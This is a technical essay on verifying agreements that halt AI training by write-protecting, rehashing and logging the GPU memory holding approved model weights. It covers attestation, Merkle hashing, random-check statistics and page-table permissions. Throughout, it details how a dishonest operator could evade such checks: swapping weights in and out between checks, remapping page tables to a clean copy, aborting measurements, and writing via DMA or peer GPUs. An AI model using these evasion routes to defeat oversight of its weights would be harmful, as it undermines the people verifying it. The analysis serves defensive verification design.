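# Write-protecting and write-logging accelerator memory that holds model weights

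## Where weights sit in an AI chip, and what a hash of them proves

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training and uses to turn an input into an output. While a chip runs the model, the weights are in the chip's memory, where software can overwrite them within seconds. Write-protection would prevent such changes, and write-logging would record them. Both could be used in agreements between states that halt or limit the training of new models but permit inference (running a finished model). Under such an agreement, an operator (the party that runs the chips) would declare certain chips for inference, and a verifier (the party that checks the declaration) would need evidence that the model on those chips stays the same.

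A matching fingerprint shows only that the approved weights were in place when the fingerprint was taken. Suppose the verifier receives a fingerprint of the weights in one of these servers at noon, and it matches that of the approved model. By 12:01 the operator may have loaded a different model or begun to train the approved one. If the operator restores the approved weights before the next check, the verifier sees two matching fingerprints and no sign of what happened in between.

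Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, address the broader problem of how governments could show each other that known computing facilities are not being used for a large training run. They assume that well-resourced states will try to cheat. One technique they mention is comparing the contents of a chip's memory with the operator's declared workload, though this comparison, too, holds only for the moment it is made.

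### Weights in memory

In its simplest form, one layer of a model multiplies a list of input numbers x by a table of weights W and passes on the product, y = Wx. An inference pass does this layer after layer. It reads W and writes only intermediate results. A training step begins with the same pass and then goes further. The software measures the error L of the output, works out the gradient ∇L (how much the error would grow or shrink if each weight moved slightly), and replaces the weights by

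W_new = W_old − η ∇L(W_old)

where η is a small step size. Practical training methods refine this formula, but they all end in new weights, and ordinary training code writes them over the old ones. Hence the interest in watching the weights at all: on a chip that only runs a fixed model, no program has cause to write to them after loading.

The AI chips discussed here hold model weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory mounted in the same package as the processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) studies the security features of one such chip, NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) with 80 GB of HBM. A model with 32 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 64 GB. The other 16 GB holds working data, mainly the intermediate results that a language model keeps for each conversation and extends with every new word. This data changes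 constantly in honest operation, so a rule against all writes to HBM would stop inference as well as training. A workable rule has to single out a weight region, the part of HBM that the operator has declared to hold the approved weights.

### Fingerprints of a large model

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of any length into 256 bits (32 bytes), and changing even one bit of the input is practically certain to change the output. The verifier can therefore store 32 bytes instead of 64 GB of weights, and never needs to see the weights, which the operator may regard as a trade secret.

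For large models, engineers often arrange hashes in a Merkle tree. The software cuts the weights into blocks, hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes the hashes in pairs until a single root hash remains, which depends on every block. Cutting 64 GB into 1 MB blocks gives 64,000 blocks and a tree of 16 levels, so someone who holds only the root can check any block using that block and 16 other hashes, which total 512 bytes. A GPU can also hash the blocks in parallel across its thousands of cores.

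*Sentry* (2025) describes a system that builds such a tree on the GPU. In one variant the system first copies the model's layers into a contiguous stretch of memory and hashes the copy, which doubles the memory that the model needs. Another variant reads the layers where they lie. The cost is the obvious difference, but for a verifier there is a worse one: a hash of a copy shows what the copy contained, and the inference software goes on reading the original. (*Sentry* also covers a kind of hash that comes out the same in whatever order the blocks go in. There the system attaches each block's index before hashing, since the right numbers in the wrong order make a different model.)

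*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a procedure for models too big for the GPU's memory. The procedure loads a chunk, hashes it, and frees the memory before loading the next, then compares the root hash with the expected value at the end. This is a sound way to check a stored model, but it is weak evidence about what the chip runs afterwards, because most of the hashed bytes are no longer on the chip when the root is compared.

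### Who computes the hash

From here on, we assume that the operator controls all ordinary software on the machine: the operating system, the hypervisor (the layer that runs virtual machines), the drivers, the inference software and every program that runs on the GPU. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) describes fully compromised software as the usual threat model in research on checking remote devices. This assumption seems the only prudent one when the operator is a state.

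A hash reported by the operator's own software proves nothing by itself, because the software can store the approved value and repeat it. To prevent this, the verifier can send a fresh random number, called a nonce, and ask for a hash of the nonce and the weights together. The operator can't answer with a recorded hash, but it can still compute the correct one from a copy of the approved weights on disk while HBM holds something else. The answer therefore proves that the operator has the weights, but not where they are.

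Attestation gives the job to a component that the operator cannot reprogram, and which signs a statement about the state of the device. Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020), in *Remote Attestation*, review many designs and find a common pattern. The verifier generates a random challenge and sends it; the device (the "prover" in security papers) computes a proof over its own state and the challenge; the verifier checks the result against the states it would accept. In the notation of De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon the response is

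H = MAC_K(Chal || AR)

where Chal is the challenge, AR the content of the attested range of memory, || means that one follows the other, and MAC is a message authentication code, a kind of hash that only a holder of the secret key K can compute. Ordinary software on the device cannot read K. The trusted code reads the memory range itself, which removes the trick with the copy on the disk.

NVIDIA's recent chips can already attest to components such as their firmware, but not to model weights. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes the procedure. The checking software generates a nonce of at least 128 bits, the GPU returns it in a signed report, and a chain of certificates links the signature to a private key that NVIDIA burned into the chip's fuses. According to Gu and colleagues, the report holds 64 records, each with the hash of a measured component such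 as firmware (the low-level code on the chip's own control processors) or a configuration. The verifier compares the records with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each version of its driver and firmware. These don't include an operator's weights, which normally aren't even on the chip yet when the check takes place. The report can still be useful because the verifier learns from it which firmware the GPU runs, and a later check of the weights may have to rely on that firmware.

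### A check made once, and the gap after it

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a check of model weights at loading. The company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter language model with the help of outside contributors it did not have to trust. The contributors' machines downloaded each new version of the weights in pieces from relay servers, put the pieces together, computed the SHA-256 hash of the whole, and compared it with a reference hash from the training servers. If the two differed, the machine discarded the download and went on to the next version, because a second attempt would probably finish too late to be useful.

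The check protected contributors, who risked a penalty if they worked with the wrong weights. It was run once per version, on the assembled download. Jaghouar and colleagues do not describe repeating it after the weights had moved into GPU memory and work had begun. The check is quite useful to an honest contributor with a faulty connection, but it cannot stop a dishonest machine owner from passing it and then loading something else.

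The time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap is the interval after a check in which data can change before it is used or checked again. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon formalize the problem as a security game and illustrate it with sensors that measure a city's energy consumption and undergo attestation once a day. An attacker installs software that falsifies the readings, then restores the original software just before the scheduled check. Keeping the schedule secret does not prevent this attack in their example, because the request arrives over a channel that the malicious software can monitor, and the software can erase itself when it detects the request.

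The equivalent for an AI chip is a swap and restore. After the noon check the operator loads other weights, uses or trains them, saves the result to the server's main memory or a disk, and puts the approved weights back before the next check. Training can resume later from the saved copy. *Sentry* puts the memory bandwidth of modern GPUs above 700 GB per second. At that rate, moving 16 GB of weights from one part of HBM to another, which takes 32 GB of reading and writing, lasts about 0.05 seconds. The link from the server's main memory is slower, but loading a model of that size over it still takes only about a second. If the checks are an hour apart, the operator loses very little time to swapping.

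Banks and colleagues name nonces as the common countermeasure to TOCTOU attacks. Nonces work against attacks that replay an old answer, which is the case they describe, but they do not help here. A nonce proves that an answer given at one o'clock is fresh, but that answer gives no information about what the memory held at half past twelve.

The problem is harder on an AI chip than on the sensors. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon work with microcontrollers that can address about 64 KB of memory, where a small circuit can monitor the few signals that accompany every write. An H100 has over a million times as much memory, and many more components can write to it.

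### How bytes in HBM can change

The most direct way to change the weights is with a compute kernel, a program that runs on the GPU's cores. Inference and training kernels run on the same cores with the same instructions, but some of a training kernel's store instructions write to the addresses of the weights. These writes pass through the chip's cache, a small fast memory between the cores and HBM, and can stay there for a while before they reach HBM. A kernel that computes a hash reads through the same cache, so it gets the new values. A monitor attached only to the HBM would not detect them until they reach HBM, and it would have nothing to record if a kernel changed some bytes and changed them back while they were still in the cache.

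Copy engines are separate units that move blocks of memory without occupying the cores. Gu and colleagues count eight logical copy engines that handle secure transfers on the H100, and ordinary programs can submit transfers to them through NVIDIA's user-level driver. Software that loads a model can use them to write the approved weights, or any other weights, into HBM.

The server's main processor, the host, can also write to GPU memory directly. It reaches the GPU over PCIe, the bus that connects the parts of a server. Each device on the bus offers windows of addresses, known as BARs, and anything the host writes to a window goes to the device. In normal operation, administrators on the host can freely read and modify the GPU's control registers and memory this way, according to Gu and colleagues. The H100 also has an optional confidential mode, which encrypts traffic in and out of the chip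 and puts a firewall between the host and a protected region of GPU memory. To see how much the host could still reach, the researchers read the main register window four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode on, 99.78 percent of the fields returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned other values, and NVIDIA has not published a full account of what those registers do.

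NVIDIA designed confidential mode to protect a tenant, who runs a virtual machine on someone else's server, from the server's owner. In the treaty case, the operator being verified is both owner and tenant. Even if the firewall were perfect, the operator could overwrite the protected region using the tenant's own kernels and copy commands.

Other devices on the bus can write to GPU memory by direct memory access (DMA), without involving the main processor. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026) documents this path for network cards, storage adapters and video equipment. The device's driver calls NVIDIA's driver to pin a region of GPU memory, which fixes the region's pages in place and returns their addresses. The device then writes to those addresses as it would to main memory. Because pinning can take milliseconds, NVIDIA advises developers to leave regions pinned after a transfer, so a device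 may keep its access long after the transfer ends. The path also works only if the server's IOMMU, which can translate and restrict the addresses devices use, is off or passes addresses through unchanged.

According to the same document, while a network card writes to GPU memory, a kernel that is already running may see old data, partly written data, or writes in the wrong order. This applies to a kernel that computes a hash, so the hash may not reflect a write that arrives during the computation.

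Software can give a GPU similar access to a neighbouring GPU's memory. NVIDIA's *Peer Device Memory Access* page describes a single call that lets one GPU access every allocation on another until software withdraws the access or either GPU resets. NVIDIA reserves the call's options argument for future use and requires it to be zero, so the call cannot grant read access without write access.

The GPU also contains small control processors. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* page covers one family of them, each with a DMA engine that can transfer data from the processor's internal memory to GPU memory. On the H100, Gu and colleagues describe two control processors that write to protected memory in normal operation. The security processor, SEC2, decrypts incoming data into it and wipes pages that programs have released. The GPU System Processor (GSP) copies data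 into it at the driver's request, and the researchers logged 3,941 such writes over the life of one virtual machine. NVIDIA signs all of this code, as Nertney stresses, and the GPU verifies the signature before running it. The operator therefore cannot substitute its own firmware, but it can still use the driver to make NVIDIA's firmware write to protected memory.

Physically tampering with the memory stacks would be another way. NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Gu and colleagues consider probing the HBM difficult and likely to destroy the chip, but an operator with thousands of chips may be willing to destroy a few.

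Nobody outside NVIDIA can say with confidence whether this list is complete for the H100. NVIDIA has published so little of the design that Gu and colleagues had to piece together the roles of the control processors from patents, a conference talk and intercepted driver traffic. A mechanism that blocks kernels from writing but overlooks the network card is of limited value, and so is one that overlooks a path the public documents omit.

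### Three claims that a matching hash can suggest

Three different claims are easy to confuse: that the stored bytes did not change, that the computation used those bytes, and that no training took place on the chip.

Matching hashes of the weight region at noon and at one o'clock, with proof that no component wrote to the region in between, would show that the stored bytes did not change during that hour. A change in memory is not necessarily a violation, because an operator that switches from one approved model to another rewrites the whole region. The rules would have to treat this as an authorised write.

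Showing that a chip computed with the hashed weights requires evidence about the computation, because an operator could leave the approved weights untouched in the weight region and serve users from a different set. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a way for customers to audit AI providers that checks the data and the computation separately. In its scheme, matching hashes show that nobody tampered with the recorded data, and a partial recomputation whose results agree within a tolerance shows that the provider computed correctly. The tolerance is needed because the last digits of such calculations vary with hardware and software, but an operator might hide small changes within it.

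*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) argues that the tolerance is mostly unnecessary. On NVIDIA hardware, a verifier can reproduce outputs to the last bit if it knows the chip model, the exact weights, how the operator split the model across chips and, with standard software, how many requests the chips processed together. This doesn't work with software that uses floating-point atomic operations, which add numbers in an unpredictable order. INTELLECT-2 used a similar but looser test. Each contributor's machine committed to the model's internal states every 32 tokens (word fragments), and a trusted machine recomputed the states and compared them. The test slowed the contributor's machine by about 1 percent. Prime Intellect relied on this test, rather than the hash at loading, to guard against contributors who ran the wrong model.

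Recomputation can verify only the outputs an operator declares. If a chip runs a second, undeclared job alongside the declared one, or runs while the records show it idle, the verifier has no output from that work to recompute.

Even if the other two claims are true, they don't prove that no training took place on the chip. The operator might train a second copy of the model elsewhere in HBM, or use the chip for a part of training that doesn't change the weights. INTELLECT-2 is a documented case of the latter. The contributors' machines only ran inference. Their outputs went to other machines, which used them for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), updated the weights and sent out a new version. Between versions, the weights on a contributor's GPU could stay bit-for-bit identical while the GPU did work that the training run depended on.

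A rule that admits only approved models would catch each new version of a model. Prime Intellect's method needed new versions often, because the project generally discarded outputs from outdated weights. But an operator can generate training data with one approved model that never changes and send the data to a site the verifier does not know about. The weight region on the declared chips would then pass every check.

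## Hashing the weights again: at intervals, at random times or continuously

The most direct way to narrow the gap is to rehash the weights while they are in HBM and compare each result with the approved value. Today's GPUs can do this without new hardware. How often they do it matters much less than whether the operator can tell when a check is coming and who controls the code that computes the hash.

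### How a GPU hashes weights in place

Software usually spreads a model across separate stretches of memory. PyTorch, a common software library for AI models, stores each layer's weights as a separate array, called a tensor, and puts each tensor wherever it finds free space. GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, has 581 tensors. Software that rehashes the weights has to find every tensor and read them all in an agreed order.

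The in-place method in *Sentry* starts with a lookup table that lists where each tensor begins and how long it is. The GPU then starts one thread (one of the many thousands of strands of a program it can run at once) for every 8,192 bytes of weights. Each thread uses the table to find its block, hashes it, and writes a digest of 32 or 64 bytes to a buffer. The last block of a tensor is usually shorter, and the thread hashes it without padding because padding it would mean writing to the model.

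A second program builds the Merkle tree from these digests, with each group of 512 threads reducing 1,024 digests to one. GPT2-XL has about a million blocks, so three rounds are enough to reach the root. The whole procedure needs 54 MB of extra memory for an 8.6 GB model.

*Sentry* also offers a lattice hash, which replaces the tree with a sum. The program treats each 64-byte digest as 32 numbers of 16 bits and adds the digests position by position, dropping whatever carries over:

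LtHash(M₁, …, M_k) = Σ h(i || M_i) mod 2¹⁶

where M_i is block i and h is an ordinary hash function. When a block changes legitimately, the program can subtract the old digest and add the new one without touching the rest of the model. This saves work for an operator that updates a model, but not for a verifier looking for changes nobody announced, because the program must still read every block to find them. Sums are also easier to forge than tree roots. Known attacks on them get cheaper as the number of blocks grows, and a large model has millions of blocks, so a verifier would want a much longer sum than 64 bytes or would simply use the tree.

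Whichever hash it uses, the program has to read the same bytes that the chip will compute with, which is easy to get wrong. The example code in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* reads a model file, hashes the contents on the GPU, and then has PyTorch read the file again. If someone replaces the file between the two reads, the check passes but PyTorch loads a different model.

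### What a full pass costs

The main tests of *Sentry* ran on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory and 768 GB per second of bandwidth. They compared it with a 64-core AMD processor that hashed the same models using standard signing software. The models ranged from a 270 MB image classifier to GPT2-XL. With the in-place tree, the GPU was between 11 times faster (the smaller GPT2, hashed with SHA-256) and 269 times faster (GPT2-XL, hashed with SHA3).

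The processor accounts for much of that spread. Its special instructions make its SHA-256 hashing faster, and the GPU's best speedup over it there was about 30 times. An A100, an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU, reached 52 times on GPT2-XL.

A verifier needs to know how long a check takes, which can't be worked out from a speedup without the baseline time. *Sentry* gives up to 26 seconds for hashing GPT2-XL on a processor, depending on the hash function. If that figure and the speedups come from the same runs, the A6000 took at most 26/269 of a second, or about 0.1 seconds, with SHA3, which is at least 89 GB per second. The same calculation gives at least 17 GB per second for the A100 with SHA-256, but the true speed is probably several times higher because 26 seconds is the time for the slowest hash function.

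Much faster hashing may be possible. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification* claims less than a millisecond per gigabyte, or over 1 TB per second, but offers no measurements to support this. It argues that memory bandwidth sets the limit and that the best GPUs read up to 3 TB per second. At that rate, reading all 80 GB of an H100's memory would take 27 milliseconds. One pass a second would use 2.7 percent of the bandwidth, and one pass a minute about 0.04 percent.

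However, the GPU also has to compute the hash. The same paper puts SHA-256 at about 64 operations for every 64 bytes, but these are rounds of some 20 instructions each. A rough count is 1,400 integer instructions per 64 bytes. The A100 has 108 multiprocessors with 64 integer units each. At about 1.4 GHz, these units can execute 9.7 trillion integer instructions per second, enough to hash about 440 GB per second if they do nothing else.

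| Basis of the estimate | Time to hash 80 GB | One pass a second | One pass a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only, at 3 TB/s | 0.027 s | 2.7% | 0.04% |
| SHA-256 arithmetic on an A100 | 0.18 s | 18% | 0.3% |
| SHA3 at the speed inferred from *Sentry* | 0.9 s | 90% | 1.5% |

The percentages are shares of whichever resource runs out first. It is harder to say how much the hashing would slow down inference. A chip that generates text spends much of its time waiting for memory and does its heavy arithmetic in separate matrix units, so some of the hashing could run in otherwise idle integer units. No one seems to have published a measurement of a hash running beside a large model on an H100 or anything newer. One pass a minute looks practical on any of these estimates, but continuous hashing, with each pass starting as the last one ends, would take up a large part of the chip's capacity.

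### Fixed and random schedules

Checks at known times catch nothing that fits between them, no matter how often the operator repeats the trick. Random checks do better. Let them arrive at an average rate λ, with the same chance in every second regardless of when the last one came (a Poisson process). A change that lasts for a time d then meets at least one check with probability

P = 1 − exp(−λd)

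With one check a minute on average, a change that lasts 10 seconds has about a 15 percent chance of being caught. An operator that makes 30 such changes has a 99.3 percent chance of being caught at least once.

Splitting the work into shorter changes does not lower the operator's risk. Thirty changes of 10 seconds carry the same risk as one change of five minutes, because only the total time with altered weights enters the formula. Spreading the work over many chips does not lower the risk either, as long as each chip has its own random schedule.

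This matters because training takes a lot of chip time. Eight chips that adjust a model for an hour spend eight chip-hours with altered weights. If each faces one random check an hour, the chance that all the checks miss is exp(−8), or 0.03 percent. At that rate, even the slowest hash in the table uses only 0.025 percent of a chip's time. But an operator that loads another model for ten seconds to answer one question gets past hourly checks 99.7 percent of the time.

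The distribution of the random intervals matters too. *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) describes small devices that hash their own memory at secret random intervals, each between a lower bound L and an upper bound U. The device hides its timer from ordinary software, so malware cannot look up when the next check is due. On a GPU, the lower bound would help a dishonest operator. A full pass uses so much of the chip that the operator's software would probably detect it, and the operator would then know that no other check was due for L seconds. If L is 30 seconds and U is 90, the operator can run different weights half the time at no risk. A Poisson schedule has no minimum interval, so it leaves no such safe period.

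ERASMUS also separates the taking of measurements from their collection, which would suit a data centre that has no live connection to the verifier. At time t the device stores the record

M_t = ⟨t, H(mem_t), MAC_K(t, H(mem_t))⟩

which contains the time, a hash of the memory, and an authentication code under the secret key K. The record can sit in unprotected memory. The operator can delete it but cannot forge a replacement, and a missing record counts as evidence against the operator. At 72 bytes each, one record a minute for 30 days comes to about 3 MB. The verifier shares the key, so it can also work out when each check was due.

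The clock needs protection as well. Otherwise the operator could alter the weights, let a check record the mismatch, delete the record, restore the weights, and turn the clock back so that the same check runs again and passes.

Some checks will fail for innocent reasons, such as a crash or a power cut. Carpent and colleagues consider letting a device abort a measurement when urgent work comes up, and point out that malware could then abort every measurement that threatens to expose it. They leave the verifier to decide whether each abort was justified, using outside information or a policy. A lenient policy would be risky here. If the rules forgive one percent of checks, and checks come once a minute, an operator that can abort a check after it starts could abort about 14 a day on each chip without penalty, and so run altered weights there for an average of 14 minutes a day.

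### Checking a sample of blocks

A check can hash a few randomly chosen blocks instead of all the weights. An H100's 80 GB of memory holds about 9.8 million blocks of 8,192 bytes. Connecting each sampled block to the root of the hash tree takes 24 other hashes, which untrusted software can supply because wrong hashes would not produce the right root.

Sampling works very well for detecting ordinary training. A block holds 4,096 weights at two bytes each, and changing any of them changes the block's hash. If a training step altered only one weight in a thousand, at random, it would change 98 percent of the blocks. One in a thousand is a deliberately low guess, not a measured rate, to allow for updates too small to register at two-byte precision. An operator could leave more blocks untouched by freezing most layers and training only a few, but a slightly larger sample would still detect the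 change.

| Blocks altered | Sample needed for a 99% chance of detection | Data to hash |
|---|---|---|
| 98% of all blocks | 2 blocks | 16 KB |
| 1% of all blocks | 459 blocks | 3.8 MB |
| 1,000 blocks | about 45,000 blocks | 370 MB |
| 10 blocks | about 3.6 million blocks | 30 GB |

A sample of 1,000 blocks would find an edit to only ten blocks about once in a thousand tries, and good odds require hashing more than a third of the memory. Ten blocks hold up to 40,960 weights, which may be enough to change a model's behavior in some narrow respect, but preventing such small edits isn't the main purpose of an agreement to halt training.

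A verifier checking for training could therefore take small samples many times a minute, with very little overhead, and add an occasional full pass to look for small edits. It would have to keep the choice of blocks secret until the program reads them, or the operator could restore the original weights in just those blocks.

### How much warning the operator needs

All of these odds assume that the check comes as a surprise, because anyone who knew it was coming could quickly restore the approved weights first. An 80 GB chip running a 32 GB model has room for a second copy of the weights in HBM. Restoring from that copy means reading 32 GB and writing 32 GB, which takes about 0.02 seconds at 3 TB per second. If the clean copy is on a neighbouring H100, copying it over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, takes about 0.07 seconds at a nominal 450 GB per second in each direction.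 Copying from the server's main memory over a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link takes half a second at a nominal 64 GB per second. (*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification* puts PCIe 5.0 at 32 GB per second, which would make it a full second.) Real transfers are somewhat slower, but the times are of the same order of magnitude.

So an operator with a second or two of warning can always pass. Passing is harder for an operator that notices a check only when the hashing starts and doesn't know the order in which the program reads the blocks. In the first millisecond, a hash running at 89 GB per second reads about 11,000 blocks, while even the copy within HBM restores less than 5 percent of the model. After a training step, nearly all of those 11,000 blocks would still be wrong, and one wrong block is enough to make the root wrong. If the operator knows the order, it only has to restore each block before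 the program reads it, and a copy within HBM is easily fast enough to stay ahead of the hash.

Hashing the weights without warning is difficult on today's GPUs, because the operator's driver starts the programs that run on them. The driver can delay a hashing program for 20 milliseconds while other software hides any tampering. A verifier could set a deadline for the answer, but on an international connection a 20-millisecond delay falls within the normal variation in network latency. The clock would have to be in the same machine or right next to it. A secret timer like the one in ERASMUS avoids the network, but it helps only if it can start the hash without going through the driver.

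### Data that moves while the hash runs

During a full pass over the weights, the operator has time to move altered data out of the way. *SMARM+* (Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon, 2026) studies the equivalent problem on microcontrollers, where malware relocates itself during a check. The traditional defence is to switch off interrupts so that nothing else can run until the hash is complete, which is awkward for a device that has to respond to events in real time. SMARM, the earlier design that SMARM+ builds on, hashes the memory block by block in a secret shuffled order and lets other programs run between blocks.

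In SMARM's worst case the malware fits into a single block and can see how many blocks the device has hashed, but not which ones. Its best strategy is to jump to a new random block after every step. With n blocks, each step then finds it with probability 1/n, so it survives the whole pass with probability

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 1/e ≈ 37 percent

for large n. Seven passes in a row reduce this to less than one in a thousand.

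Altered weights are much easier to detect because they fill more blocks, and a single training step changes millions of them. If the altered weights fill m blocks at any moment instead of one, the chance that a pass misses them all drops to about exp(−m), which is 0.005 percent for ten blocks.

These numbers depend on keeping the order secret, and a GPU has no obvious place to keep it. A list of n blocks in shuffled order takes n⌈log₂ n⌉ bits. For 9.8 million blocks this is about 29 MB, which would all have to be in memory that the operator can't read. One variant of SMARM+ avoids the list by calculating each position from a short secret key, using format-preserving encryption (a cipher that turns one block number into another). This variant is somewhat slower, but only the key needs protection.

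SMARM also assumes that nothing writes to a block while the device hashes it. A single-core microcontroller can guarantee this by briefly disabling interrupts. A GPU hashes thousands of blocks at once while other kernels, the copy engines and perhaps a network card keep running. Pausing all of them for a full pass would stop inference for between 0.03 and 0.9 seconds, by the estimates above. Only some services could tolerate this once a minute.

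Even an honest operator can fail the check if it loads another approved model during a pass, because the program then hashes some blocks of the old model and some of the new one, and the root matches neither. To prevent this, authorised writes would have to wait until the hash is finished.

### Trusting the code that computes the hash

The hashing program runs on the chip being checked, and the operator controls all the ordinary software on that chip. The operator could therefore modify the program to skip the weights and hash a clean copy stored elsewhere. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) tries to establish trust in a program on an A100 without relying on any security hardware in the GPU.

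The method uses timing. A small verifier runs on the same server, inside an SGX enclave (a protected area of an Intel processor), and sends random challenges to a program on the GPU. The program computes a checksum over its own code, seeded with the challenges. It reads the code in a pseudo-random pattern, mixes in the address of each read, and keeps rewriting some of its own instructions according to the checksum so far. An attacker who runs altered code and redirects the reads to a clean copy needs extra instructions in every round, and the delay adds up. The program also occupies all 108 multiprocessors and every register, and does further arithmetic during the 250 to 500 cycles that each memory read takes, which is meant to leave the attacker no spare capacity. The verifier accepts the program if the checksum is right and arrives on time.

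The two sides then agree on a secret key, and the trusted program hashes whatever program the user wants to run next. In our case, this would be the code that hashes the weights.

SAGE makes assumptions that a treaty verifier could not accept as they stand. It trusts the GPU driver and the software layer above it, both of which a state operator would control, and leaves moving them into the enclave to future work. The verifier must also know the exact hardware and clock speed, and must run the checksum on the fastest GPU in the machine. An operator with newer chips could secretly run the checksum on one of them and finish early enough to hide the tampering. The threat model excludes physical attacks on the GPU chip or the Intel processor. The checksum also needs the entire GPU, so inference has to stop whenever the verifier wants to renew its trust.

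Ivanov and colleagues also found it hard to write code that no attacker can speed up when NVIDIA does not document the chip's instruction set. The A100, for example, has no instruction to clear the instruction cache, so they had to overflow the cache to flush it. NVIDIA could make this much easier with small changes.

Even unmodified hashing code can read the wrong memory. Programs use virtual addresses, which page tables translate into physical locations, and the operator's driver manages those tables. The driver could map the hashing program's addresses to an untouched copy of the approved weights and the inference program's addresses to something else. A deadline is little help against this, because a clean copy in HBM is as quick to read as the real weights. If the copy is in main memory, fetching a sample of 1,000 blocks takes only about 0.13 milliseconds at the link's nominal speed.

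In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) mention a way to move the hashing off the chip. Their broader proposal, flexHEG, would add a checking processor and a tamper-protected enclosure to AI chips. As one quick retrofit, they suggest plugging a separate device into a free PCIe slot and having it read the HBM by DMA, as network cards already do. The verifier could then inspect and trust its own simple device instead of code on the GPU.

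The reads would still have to pass through hardware that the operator owns. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated operator might be able to fake them, and that NVIDIA's confidential mode currently blocks this kind of access. The operator's driver also supplies the addresses for the device to read, so the operator can again point it to a clean copy of the weights. Speed is less of an obstacle. Reading 80 GB over PCIe takes at least 1.25 seconds and competes with the server's other traffic, but small random samples would add little traffic.

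Firmware signed by the manufacturer could also do the hashing, since the operator can't replace it and the chip can already attest to its version. It would need to read physical memory directly and start without relying on the driver.

### Why gaps always remain

De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues argue that a device which measures itself again and again can never fully close the TOCTOU gap. Some time always passes between two measurements. To be certain of catching every change, this time has to be shorter than the fastest change worth making. They express the cost as utilisation, the share of processor cycles that remains for useful work:

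U = C_app / (C_app + C_RA)

Here C_app is the number of cycles the application gets between two measurements, and C_RA is the number one measurement takes. Detection is guaranteed only if C_app < C_Adv, where C_Adv is the number of cycles the fastest malware needs to arrive, do its work and erase itself.

In their example C_Adv is one million cycles. Hashing 4 KB of program memory takes 3.6 million cycles, or about half a second on a typical microcontroller at 8 MHz. So

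U < 10⁶ / (10⁶ + 3.6 × 10⁶) ≈ 21.74 percent

and the device spends almost four-fifths of its time checking itself. They think that the real figure would often be worse, because some attacks, such as switching a single output to set off a machine, need far fewer than a million cycles. Random intervals don't rescue the scheme in their view. To make the chance of escape negligible, even the longest possible interval has to be shorter than the attack.

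The formula carries over to a GPU if we use seconds instead of cycles and assume that hashing stops all other work. At the slow estimate of 0.9 seconds for a full pass, the chip keeps up to 92 percent of its time for inference if the shortest change worth making lasts 10 seconds. If that change lasts 0.1 seconds, roughly enough to swap a 32 GB model in and out within HBM and run it for a moment, the chip keeps 10 percent. A kernel can overwrite a single weight and restore it within microseconds, and catching a change that short would leave almost no time for inference. The real loss would be smaller, since a GPU can hash and run a model at the same time, but then the hashing method has to allow for data that changes during the pass.

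The argument's standard of success carries over less well. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues want to catch every episode, which makes sense for malware that may need to succeed only once. A training run has to go undetected for hours on many chips, and repeated random checks reduce its chances of doing so even when each check is likely to miss. Occasional random rehashing would probably be enough against training in the weight region, if something outside the operator's control picked the moment, ran the hash, and read the same physical memory as the inference software. Against a ten-second swap or a microsecond edit, hashing more often adds a lot of overhead and gains very little. For such cases, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues turn to a small circuit that records the latest write.

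## Read-only permissions in the GPU's page tables

Rehashing can miss a change that lasts only microseconds. Hardware that blocked the write would prevent the change, and GPUs already have such hardware. The page tables that translate a compute kernel's addresses can also mark memory as read-only. But the operator's own driver manages these tables.

### From a store instruction to HBM

When a training kernel tries to write a new value over an old weight, its store instruction contains a virtual address, which the chip has to translate into a physical address. *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* (Guo, Zhang and Yang, 2024) describes how NVIDIA's chips do this. The memory management unit (MMU) keeps recent translations in small caches called TLBs. If the address isn't there, the MMU looks it up in a five-level page table. Each running program has its own page table, which the driver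 stores in GPU memory.

NVIDIA's *Pascal MMU Format Changes* gives the page-table layout for Pascal, a chip generation from 2016. A virtual address has 49 bits. The top two bits select one of four entries in the first table, which points to a second table. The next nine bits select one of 512 entries in the second table, nine more do the same in a third, and eight select one of 256 entries in a fourth. For 2 MB pages, the largest size, the lookup ends there and the last 21 bits give the position within the page. Smaller pages need a fifth table.

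The final entry holds the page's physical address and permissions. If the driver has set the Read-Only bit, the write faults and never reaches the page. If not, the write goes through to the cache and later to HBM. A separate Atomic-Disable bit covers atomic operations, which read a value, change it and write it back in one step. The document doesn't specify whether the Read-Only bit also stops atomic operations, so it would be safer for the driver to set both bits on pages that hold weights.

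Newer chips have the same permission in a slightly different place. *Add MMU v2 page table types* (2026), a patch for the Linux driver Nova, puts it at bit 6 of a 64-bit entry for the Turing, Ampere (including the A100) and Ada generations. An earlier version of the patch traces this layout to a header file in NVIDIA's open kernel modules, the part of its driver with published source code. For the H100 generation and later, *Add MMU v3 page table types* describes a single Page Classification Field that replaces the separate bits for privilege, read-only access, atomics and caching.

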